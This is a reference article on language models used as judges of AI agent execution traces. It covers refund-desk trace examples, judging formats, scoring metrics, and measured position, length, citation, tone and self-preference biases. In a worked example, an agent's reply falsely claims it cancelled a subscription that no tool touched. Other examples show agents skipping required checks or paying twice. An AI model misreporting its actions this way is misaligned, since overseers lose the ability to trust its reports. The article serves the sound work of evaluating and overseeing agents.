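# Language-model judges of AI execution traces: bias, passivity and shallowness

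## What execution traces are and how language models judge them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and choosing each step based on what earlier steps returned. An execution trace records the agent's reasoning, tool calls, their results and the final reply from one run. Many papers call this a trajectory, and engineers also call it a transcript or log. Developers use traces to find out whether an agent completed its task and, if not, which step went wrong.

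Agents now produce more traces than people can read, so developers often have a second language model grade them. This model, the judge, receives some or all of a trace and instructions in ordinary language, then returns a verdict. The practice grew out of earlier work in which language models graded single chat answers, and much of the evidence about judges' faults still comes from that work.

### A refund run

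Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, describes a simulated support desk for an online retailer. A customer wants a refund on an order. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure, and a correct run takes six steps:

1. Verify who the customer is.
2. Look up the order.
3. Read the refund policy for the item in that order.
4. Check eligibility, which also fixes the amount the shop may pay back.
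5. Issue a refund of exactly that amount, or escalate the case if the customer is not eligible.
6. Reply to the customer, claiming only what the tool results support.

For each step, the trace records a thought, a tool call with its arguments, and the result. Like a real payment service, the refund tool will pay out even if the agent never checked whether the order was eligible. An agent can therefore skip step 4, refund the full price, and happen to pay the right amount. It can also send the same reply as an agent that followed the procedure, so the difference shows only in the intermediate steps.

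The trace is also distinct from the state of the world. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, uses "outcome" only for the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Real traces also contain more kinds of data than the refund run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists timestamps, token usage and error codes among the usual contents, along with any scores from earlier grading.

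### Why programs and people fall short

A fixed program can grade part of a refund run very well. For example, it can compare the sum paid with the sum authorised, and it will give the same answer every time at almost no cost. Mohammadi wrote a checker with eight such rules and planted six types of fault in correct runs. The checker caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. In one missed type, the agent looked up the order a second time instead of looking up the policy, which broke no rule because the rules did not specify the sequence of tool calls. In the other, the reply contained an invented promise, which no rule checked for.

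Mohammadi then added a rule that required the tools in the correct order, and it caught all 50 of the repeated lookups. He also applied it to runs in which a language model, rather than a script, drove the agent. Of 47 runs that passed the original eight rules, the new rule flagged 27, mostly because the agent had escalated the case more than once. Some of these runs may deserve a flag, since 17 escalated without any eligibility check. But the written procedure requires that check before money moves, and escalating a case moves no money, so the rule gives a fixed answer to a question that needs interpretation. Anthropic likewise warns against tests that require an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee.

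Other programmatic checks are similarly brittle. Dubois and colleagues searched traces of cybersecurity tasks for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed refusals that were worded differently. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compares the official rule-based checks for web tasks with expert labels and finds that the rules consistently underestimate how often agents succeed, while a judge built on GPT-4o tended to overestimate it. Anthropic advises using programs wherever they can do the job and language models where they cannot.

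People can interpret traces, but there are too many for them to read. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 sessions of coding agents working on public software projects, with about 75.6 million log entries and an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. Reading them at one minute per session would take about 10,600 hours, and careful labelling takes far longer than a minute per session. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 traces of agents operating phones, using video playback, screenshots and the agent's reasoning. Two to four students labelled each trace. Pairs of labellers agreed on whether the run had succeeded 88.4% of the time, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. Human labels are the usual ground truth for testing a judge, but they also contain some noise.

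### The forms of judging

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general scheme as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the item under evaluation, C is the context (usually a prompt template), ⊕ is whatever operation joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. The forms of judging differ in what E is, which affects what x and C have to contain.

The simplest verdict on one run is a pass/fail decision or a single score, which may range from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. The judge needs the task instruction and at least some record of what the agent did. A pass/fail prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) supplies the task instruction and the trace, instructs the judge to be neutral and look for errors, and requires an explanation followed by "true" or "false".

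A judge can also read two candidates together, here two runs on the same refund request, and name the better one. Gu and colleagues describe a version with two options, one that adds a tie, and one with four options, which lets the judge distinguish two good candidates from two bad ones. This last distinction matters for agents because, with only two options, the judge names a winner even when both runs refund the wrong amount, and the verdict does not show that both failed.

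A rubric breaks the verdict into a written list of criteria. In Anthropic's example for a refund conversation, the criteria are that the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had fetched. The judge can assess empathy from the conversation alone, but it must see the tool's result to assess the use of the policy. Separate programs in the same example check that the refund went through and that the agent called the required tools, so the language model judges only the agent's prose.

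The most demanding form is locating an error. One of Mohammadi's judges reads every thought, call and result, then returns the number of the first faulty step and a fault type from a fixed list. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) goes further with agents that operate a desktop computer. Its judge receives the entire trace in one request and identifies the agent's subgoal at each step, whether that subgoal was feasible at that point, and whether the agent advanced or completed it. Commercial evaluations often ask looser questions. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* suggests asking whether the agent picked the right tool, or whether it broke an instruction or safety policy.

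A judge's view, meaning the material it receives, is often much narrower than the trace. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges of web agents read the goal, the web address and action at each step, the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters per step, and a text rendering of the final page cut to 12,000 characters. They receive no screenshots. One of Mohammadi's judges reads only the customer's request and the final reply. Both count as judging an agent's run, so a judge's performance figure means little without a description of its view.

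### How researchers score a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with ground truth, which comes from human annotators, a program that inspects the result, or faults inserted on purpose. For pass/fail verdicts, the comparison gives four counts. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts below for a judge of single model answers. Here the rows stand for refund runs instead, but the arithmetic is the same.

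| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Failed runs | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Success recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, here 800 of 800, or 100%. Failure recall is the share of failed runs that it rejects, 40 of 200, or 20%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 840 of 1,000, or 84%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, or 60%. A judge that passed every run would have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

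Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge passed the same share of runs at random. In the table, p₀ is 0.84. The judge passes 96% of runs and 80% of runs succeed, so pₑ is 0.96 × 0.80 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.776, and kappa is about 0.29.

A judge that misses four out of five failures can still have an accuracy of 84%, and accuracy becomes more misleading as failures become rarer. If both recalls stay the same but only 20 of the 1,000 runs failed, the judge catches 4 failures, misses 16, and has an accuracy of 98.4%. Its balanced accuracy stays at 60%. A judge that never rejected anything would have an accuracy of 98%, so accuracy here barely reflects whether the judge detects failures.

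The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two judges. In another example from Collot and colleagues, again on single answers, 83 of 1,000 items are violations. One judge catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms; a second catches 47 and raises 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (89.5% against 84.7%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because they want judges that can compare models. The difference a judge measures between two models' failure rates is the true difference multiplied by the sum of the judge's two recalls minus one. For the judge in the table, that factor is 0.2, so a real gap of ten percentage points would appear as two. The same relation lets an evaluator correct a measured pass rate. A team that pays a person to review every rejected run might still reasonably prefer the judge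 with fewer false alarms, which is a reason to publish both recalls and not just their average.

Researchers disagree about kappa. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot answers to users with signs of psychosis, prefers it to another common measure, saying that it handles unbalanced classes robustly. Collot and colleagues argue that kappa depends on the class balance, and a calculation from their results supports this. Their judge that catches 63 of 83 violations has a kappa of about 0.38. With the same recall on each class, its kappa would be about 0.61 on a set where half the items were violations. Kappa is still useful for comparing two annotators when neither's labels are treated as correct, but its values can't be compared across test sets with different failure rates.

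The two sources also use "recall" differently. The mobile-agent benchmark counts success as the positive class, so its recall is success recall. Mohammadi reports failure recall, which is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags.

### Three complaints

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, January 2026) argues for agentic judges, which run their own checks before reaching a verdict. It begins with three criticisms of ordinary judges. First, they have built-in biases, such as favoring long answers or text that resembles their own output. Second, they are passive observers that rate how plausible an answer looks and cannot verify it against the world. Third, they suffer "cognitive overload" when they have to score many criteria in one pass, so they give a coarse score and miss specific defects.

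The survey supports these complaints with citations rather than its own measurements, and the categories overlap. Suppose a judge accepts an agent's false statement that a refund went through. The judge may be biased towards confident prose, it may have had no access to the payment record, or it may have had the record in its prompt and failed to use it. The categories also differ in kind, because "overload" names a suspected cause, by analogy with human psychology, while the other two name a behaviour and a lack of access. In a revised version from November 2026, You and colleagues emphasise missing evidence most and formally define the passive judge as one confined to the material supplied.

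### Three tests

The rest of this reference groups faults by what an experimenter would have to change to expose them, a working division of its own.

A judge is biased if irrelevant changes to what it is shown consistently shift its verdicts across many pairs of original and altered inputs. For example, the verdict on a correct refund run should stay the same if the reply gains two courteous sentences that make no new claim, or if the judge is told that a model from its own family produced the run, because the steps and the money refunded are the same. What counts as irrelevant depends on the criteria. Anthropic's rubric rewards empathy, so the courteous sentences may properly earn credit under it. A single changed verdict doesn't prove much, because verdicts can change even when the input doesn't. When Mohammadi reran one judge's prompt on the same traces with a newer version of the software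 that served the model, 111 of 400 verdicts changed.

A judge's fault is passivity when the decisive evidence lies outside what it is shown. Suppose an agent refunds the full price of an order but skips the eligibility check. The amount is still correct and the reply is word for word the same as in a run that includes the check, so a judge that reads only the request and the reply can't tell the two runs apart, however capable it is. Mohammadi's experiment on such pairs confirms this. Showing the judge the agent's steps exposes the missing check, but even a complete trace doesn't show everything. If the refund tool reports success and the payment then fails at the bank, someone has to check the account to find out.

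A judgment is shallow when the judge can see the decisive evidence but doesn't use it. In one of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent follows the procedure perfectly but ends its reply with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." None of the seven tools cancels subscriptions, and no tool result mentions a subscription. A careful person reading the trace would have caught the false claim, but a judge with the whole trace in its prompt went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

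Which label applies depends on what the judge can see as well as on the run. If the judge reads only the reply, its fault on the subscription sentence becomes passivity, because it has no way to check what the tools did. Reasoning cut off after 400 characters is also hidden from the judge. Under these definitions, overload is one of several possible causes of shallowness, and self-preference is a bias in which the irrelevant feature is authorship. Leniency means that a judge's recall is much lower for failures than for successes, a pattern that bias, passivity and shallowness can each produce.

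## Judgments swayed by order, length, format and authority

Researchers testing a judge for bias most often vary the order of two candidates, the length or formatting of an answer, or marks of authority such as citations, then count how often the verdict changes. Nearly all of these tests used single chat answers, and only a few used traces.

### The order-swap test

Suppose a judge compares two refund runs, P and Q. Both agents checked eligibility and paid the right amount, and the runs differ only in the wording of the reply. The judge picks P as the better run when P comes first in the prompt and Q when Q comes first, so its two verdicts contradict each other.

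The experimenter should record the verdict from each order and each winner's position, then enter one result for the pair. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a cautious rule under which a candidate wins only if it wins in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. When the verdicts disagree, keeping only the first could give a candidate a win that came from its place in the prompt. Dropping the pair would make the judge look more consistent than it is.

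A judge's preference for one position becomes visible over many pairs. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of runs, each in both orders. The same run wins both times in 70 pairs, whichever run is shown first wins both times in 24, and whichever is shown second wins both times in 6. The judge is consistent on 70% of pairs and leans towards the first position. If the other 30 pairs had split 15 and 15, consistency would still be 70% but there would be no lean, and the verdicts might simply vary on close calls. Repeating the prompt in the same order shows how many verdicts change by chance.

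*MEDit-Bench* (2026) found that a judge of edited videos strongly favored the edit shown first. The human edit beat the AI edit 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second, while repeated runs in the same order agreed closely. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on pairs of good answers and damaged copies. On English text, the good answer won only 7 percentage points more often when it came first, yet 37% of the pairs received different verdicts in the two orders. A judge can therefore show little position bias on average and still be very inconsistent.

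Agreement between the two orders doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges of single answers matched the reference label on only 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order left the winner unchanged. They matched it on 47–51% of the pairs where swapping changed the winner, but a figure near half is expected there because one of two contradictory verdicts must be right.

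### MT-Bench and CALM

Zheng and colleagues tested whether answer order swayed three judges, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and asked each judge to compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases, but part of this was a preference for the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second answer. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

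Zheng and colleagues used a "repetitive list" test to check whether judges favor longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original one. A judge failed if it rated the longer version as better. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 both failed on 91.3% of the answers, and GPT-4 failed on 8.7%, or 2 of the 23. All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

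Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, turned such tests into a catalogue of twelve biases called CALM. Besides position and length, it covers:

- fake citations (authority)
- a claim that most people prefer one answer (bandwagon)
- the name of a well-known model (compassion fade)
- an irrelevant detail about an assistant (distraction)
- emotional tone (sentiment)
- a note about an assistant's social identity (diversity)
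- broken reasoning with a correct result (fallacy oversight)
- an instruction to solve the question before judging (chain of thought)
- knowledge that an answer is a revision (refinement awareness)
- the judge's own authorship (self-enhancement), which is self-preference under another name.

To test for most of these biases, experimenters have another language model rewrite one answer, or they alter the prompt. They then measure the robustness rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

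Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report three problems with CALM's design. The better answer always comes first in its data, so a judge that favours the first answer looks accurate. Most of the citations in its released file belong to other questions. Its robustness rate also counts random changes as bias.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object to some of the bias categories. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has misjudged the answer's quality without being swayed by anything irrelevant. They call this a judgment error and don't count it as bias. They also exclude fallacy oversight, which is a form of shallowness.

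### Judges since 2025

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to measure bias separately from error. They start from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For features such as length or citations, a language model rewrites both answers, weakening the feature in the better one and adding it to the worse one. A second model then checks the rewritten pair, and the researchers discard it if the ranking no longer holds. The benchmark covers twelve biases, with 291 to 500 pairs for each.

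The bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 3,777 of 4,504 original pairs correctly, but got 384 of those wrong after the change, a rate of 10.2%. That was the lowest overall rate among the eleven judges that write out a verdict. The highest was 42.4%, for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically for judging.

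Strong judges were more susceptible to some biases than to others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's bias rate was 3.1% for citations, 11.2% for length and 22.1% for attractive formatting. OpenAI's o4-mini had rates of 5.6% for citations, 30.5% for length and 13.7% for formatting. Accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness to bias. Two scoring models that were right on about 83% of the original pairs had bias rates of 11.4% and 23.3%.

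Each test checks for bias in only one direction, so these rates miss bias in the other. Most of the tests add the feature to the worse answer, so a judge that marks down every citation looks robust. In the order test, the better answer comes first in the original pair and second in the altered one. A judge that favours the second place is therefore more likely to pick the better answer after the swap, and appears unaffected. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this bias in *BayesJudge* (2026), choosing the second place in both orders in 794 of its 908 order-affected verdicts on pairs of summaries.

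In an October 2026 study, Lukassen and colleagues retested nine of CALM's biases on two older judges, five language models from 2026 and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing text, which makes it much cheaper to run. To catch biases in either direction, they put the better answer first in half the pairs and tried citations, padding and emotional tone on the better answer as well as the worse one.

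They also sent every original prompt twice to measure how often verdicts change by chance. The excess is E = CR − RR, where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated and RR is the share that stay the same when it is altered. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, kept 91% of its verdicts when the prompt was repeated and 85% when the answers swapped places, an excess of 6 percentage points. They count a result as a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 points. The excess can understate the effect of altering the prompt, because a random flip in the verdict sometimes cancels the flip that the alteration caused.

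The table gives the excess for eight of the study's twelve tests, all on single answers. Each range runs from the least affected model to the most affected.

| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 language models | Eight typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swap places | 37 | 21 | 1–6 | 8–24 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0–3 | 0–10 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10–19 | 2–14 |
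| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9–32 | 8–18 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26–35 | 8–38 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1–6 | 3–27 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1–6 | 2–21 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29–38 | 24–39 |

Position bias had almost disappeared from the 2026 language models, though not from the typed decision models. Swapping the answers still changed 4% to 15% of the 2026 models' verdicts, a figure that includes changes due to chance. Smaller and older judges can be much less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), reversing the order of 1,120 answer pairs gave inconsistent verdicts in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

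Some biases have also reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded citations and padding, while the 2026 models marked them down. Adding a fake citation to the worse answer raised the 2026 models' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 31%. The rise doesn't mean the models judged better, because they penalized the citation whichever answer it was in.

Tone had an even larger effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut the 2026 models' median accuracy from 97% to 30%. However, both answers in this set are correct and differ only in clarity and coherence, which an emotional rewrite can reduce. Lukassen and colleagues accept that part of the effect may be a fair response to a less clear answer.

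Formatting can change verdicts even when the answers stay the same. Moving the same text into separate labelled fields of the request changed 0.8% of verdicts from one typed decision model, Jev, and 10.4% from another, Solar Decide. The typed models' probabilities partly indicate which verdicts are unstable. For most of the changes tested, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional tone, or a citation on the better answer, flipped even confident verdicts.

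### When length or a source is evidence

Length and citations often go along with quality, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. A refund trace that includes the eligibility check is longer and better than one that skips it. A reply that cites the returns policy deserves credit if the policy contains the cited rule. A judge with no other information would be right to rely on these features, but a judge with the trace in its prompt can do better by distinguishing a useful extra step, such as the eligibility check, from a needless second lookup.

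A judge's preference for a feature is an error if it remains when the feature no longer carries evidence. An experimenter could check this with four versions of a refund run, varying whether the reply cites the policy and whether the policy text in the trace supports or contradicts the agent's claim. If the citation raises the score by the same amount either way, the judge is responding only to the presence of a citation. If it raises the score only when the policy supports the claim, the judge is using the evidence. The comparison works only if the judge can read the policy; otherwise the problem is passivity.

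By this standard, the repetitive-list test measures length bias cleanly, since the added text contains nothing new. The citation tests are harder to interpret. Lukassen and colleagues used citations that a language model had invented, and some are absurd, such as one that attributes a remark about a bird leaving its nest to Nelson Mandela. A reader who spots a fabricated source has good reason to trust the answer less, even if the rest of it is better than the alternative. The results therefore can't show whether the judges were biased or sensibly suspicious, and Lukassen and colleagues say that a test with real citations is needed.

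Padding falls between these cases. The prompt told the judges to disregard length, so a judge that marked down an answer only for being long ignored its instructions, but some of the penalty was fair if the repetition also made the answer less clear. A claimed majority is a simpler case, because "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better" is an unsupported statement about the answer and adds nothing to it. Similar claims can also mislead a judge that has tools. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved in a database migration, but still failed the migration because of a false note from an "expert".

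### Longer traces

BabelJudge extends these tests to agents. KC starts with a correct reference trace and damages a copy, so the right verdict is known without human labels. The judge sees both traces in both orders, either as a bare list of tool calls and results or with the agent's thoughts included. There are nine ways to damage the copy:

1. Change the value of an argument, such as the sum to refund.
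2. Replace a tool's name with that of another tool in the trace.
3. Insert a call to a tool that does not exist.
4. Remove an argument that a tool requires.
5. Add a meaningless argument.
6. Remove an intermediate step.
7. Alter the result that a tool returned.
8. Cut the trace off halfway.
9. Append redundant, repeated steps.

Only the padding in item 9 tests for length bias. Trajectory-length bias is the share of these comparisons in which the judge prefers the longer trace. An unbiased judge could call a tie or, if it valued efficiency, prefer the shorter trace, but it would have no reason to prefer the longer one.

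KC's other measures test for "argument blindness" and "hallucination blindness", his terms for a judge's failure to notice a wrong argument or an invented tool. These changes make the trace worse, so the verdict should reflect them, and a judge that misses them is shallow rather than biased. BabelJudge combines both kinds of failure in one reliability score for agents, so a low score doesn't show whether the judge favors long traces or misses errors in them.

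Padding a trace with repeated steps can do harm as well as add length. A second policy lookup only wastes a call, but a second refund call may pay the customer twice. A judge that prefers the trace with the double payment has missed a serious fault, whether or not it favors longer traces. A test meant to isolate length bias should therefore repeat only steps that have no side effects.

BabelJudge's results so far cover only single answers, judged by Qwen2.5-7B in four languages. For each language, BabelJudge damaged 10 reference answers in five ways at two levels of severity and showed each pair in both orders, giving 200 comparisons. The judge preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English and 25% in Hindi, but each language had only 40 padded comparisons, so these rates represent 3 and 10 verdicts. KC reports no scores for traces, so the size of trajectory-length bias remains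 unknown.

There is slightly more evidence about order. *AgentLens* (2026) had judges review the traces of two coding agents side by side, then swapped the agents' positions. If order had no effect, the score for one agent's advantage would change sign but keep its size. Across many reviews, order effects appeared secondary, though the paper cautions that this doesn't prove they are absent. Order could still shift individual reviews in opposite directions, and these shifts would cancel out.

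Some working systems do not test for order effects. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a judge that compares several traces of attempts at abstract puzzles. The judge runs three times with the traces in the same order, so agreement among the runs can't reveal a preference for one position, which every run would share. The paper names length and format as further possible biases and corrects for none of the three.

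### What the remedies correct

The most direct remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders. With a typed decision model, the two probabilities can be averaged. Lukassen and colleagues found that averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points across the eight typed models, and only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from zero. The main benefit is that neither answer gains an advantage from its position. Judging both orders requires twice as many judgments, and it doesn't correct for the influence of padding, tone or citations, which stay with the answer when it moves. It also doesn't help a judge that gives pass/fail verdicts on one trace at a time, because there is no pair to reorder.

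Randomizing the order is cheaper. In a large comparison of two agents, it balances out any advantage from appearing first or second, but each verdict may still depend on the order. Zheng and colleagues also found that adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, at four times the cost per call. They warn that the judge may have become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and that the examples could introduce new biases.

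Telling the judge to ignore a feature is not enough to prevent bias. Every prompt in the October 2026 study told the judge to disregard order and length, yet all eight typed models had a position bias and all five 2026 language models marked the better answer down when it was padded. The study did not test a prompt without those instructions, so they may have helped a little.

The evidence for length control is weaker than its popularity suggests. Zhou and colleagues list length-adjusted scores among existing remedies, and KC recommends adjusting for length in the judge's prompt, but neither measures the gain. Padding the better answer raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 95% but lowered the median accuracy of the 2026 models from 97% to 85%. A fixed penalty for long answers would therefore offset the older judge's bias but make the newer judges worse. In traces, deleting repeated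 steps before judging could also remove evidence that a refund was issued twice.

Hiding irrelevant fields works when the misleading information is outside the answer. The table above shows the gain, because the original prompts are identical except that they lack the added information. Removing a claimed majority would prevent about 1 to 6 changed verdicts per 100 for the 2026 language models and 3 to 27 for the typed models. Removing model names would prevent 1 to 6 per 100 for the language models and 2 to 21 for the typed models. An evaluator can safely hide the agent's name or another reviewer's vote, but a reply's tone and citations are part of what the judge has to assess.

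The largest measured reduction comes from training. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs in which the worse answer carried a misleading feature, and its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without those pairs lowered the rate only to 20.7%. However, the judge trained with the pairs agreed with reference labels less often than the one trained without them on all four general tests, by between 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points.

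The trained judge may also have learned to penalise the added features instead of ignoring them. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the altered ones. A judge that ignored the features should score about the same on both. The rise could also have occurred because the rewriting made some pairs easier. Putting the same features on the better answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did with citations and padding, would show which explanation is right.

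## Self-preference, or favouring one's own output

A judge shows self-preference when it overrates its own output, relative to a trusted rating, by more than it overrates the output of others. Suppose a model writes the reply in a refund run and then scores that reply 8 out of 10, while a careful expert gives it 7. The model has overrated its own reply by one point. If it also adds a point to every other model's reply, the bias is closer to leniency than to self-preference.

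The term often also covers a judge's preference for its model family, meaning other models from the same developer. Most measurements of either bias use single chat answers, and only a handful use agent runs.

### Why a win rate is not enough

The simplest test has a judge compare its own answers with another model's and counts how often it picks its own. A high count may only mean that the judge's answers were better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a judge compares its answers with a much weaker model's, correctly prefers its own every time, and is labelled a "narcissist" as a result.

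Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the same questions. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the time with Qwen as the judge, 50.0% with Llama as the judge, and 54.5% with a panel of three other models. By the panel's standard, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5. Without the panel, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly.

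A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model that answers a hard question wrongly often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one either. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time. Those picks count as favouritism in a win rate, even though the judge would pick another model's wrong answer just as often. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the "narcissists" paper attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty.

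When questions have checkable answers, researchers can count the cases in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. For open-ended questions, they need some other way to estimate the quality of the answers.

### The DBG score

Chen and colleagues use the panel of other models as that estimate. Their DBG score, published in June 2025, is the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge, their name for the trusted rater. They assume that a judge's score for an answer is roughly its true quality plus the judge's bias towards it. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the rival answer, and let b be the judge's bias towards its own answer. The judge then picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The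 score is the average difference over all questions:

DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Self-preference here is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold panel gives those answers. The panel consists of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Every judge reads each pair of answers in both orders.

The DBG depends on the quality gap as well as the bias. If two answers are equally good, a bias of b = 0.4 raises the judge's probability of picking its own answer from 50% to about 60%, a DBG of 10 points. If the judge's own answer is much better, with δ = 2.5, the same bias raises the probability only from about 92.4% to 94.8%, or 2.4 points. This affects the comparison between two reasoning models that Chen and colleagues tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8 points and QwQ-32B scored 0.6. But the panel gave QwQ's answers a 92.4% win rate, so QwQ's score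 could not have exceeded 7.6 however biased it was.

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models favour their own output less. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct had a DBG of 41.7 points against answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen had 2.1. Guessing could explain much of this difference. If the panel gave the smaller model's answers an 8% win rate against Llama's, a judge picking at random would give them 50%, producing a DBG of 42 points without any preference for its own work. A high DBG is therefore weak evidence of self-preference unless the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

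The main weakness is the gold panel. Averaging three models cancels their biases only if those biases point in different directions. If all three overrate long, heavily structured answers, a judge that writes short answers and rates them fairly will appear to favour its own answers. Chen and colleagues compared the panel with human raters on 100 questions answered by two Llama models. The panel gave the larger model a 66% win rate and the humans gave it 63%, but they agreed on the winner of only 74% of individual pairs. Chance could account for a three-point gap on 100 questions, but the gap is larger than the DBG scores of several of the big models, so small DBG scores are hard to interpret.

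### Comparing answers of equal quality

Another approach is to give the judge pairs in which neither answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this in April 2026 with 20 models and 100 questions. The method has four steps:

1. Each model answers every question.
2. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro score each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25.
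3. Each model compares its own answers with equal answers from other models, in both orders. The researchers record a self-preference only when it picks its own answer both times.
4. Each model also compares pairs of equal answers that other models wrote. For each pair, the researchers designate one answer as the target and record how often the judge picks it both times.

The bias score is the rate in step 3 minus the baseline rate in step 4. These are the results for six of the judges:

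| Judge | Picks own answer both times | Baseline | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no clear bias. Yang and colleagues also tested whether each judge could pick the better answer when the two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven judges did so less than 80% of the time, so their bias scores mean little. Of the other thirteen, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four disfavoured themselves by more than 8, and three fell in between. LongCat-Flash-Chat was the most accurate judge on the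 clear-cut pairs, at 87%, but also the most biased.

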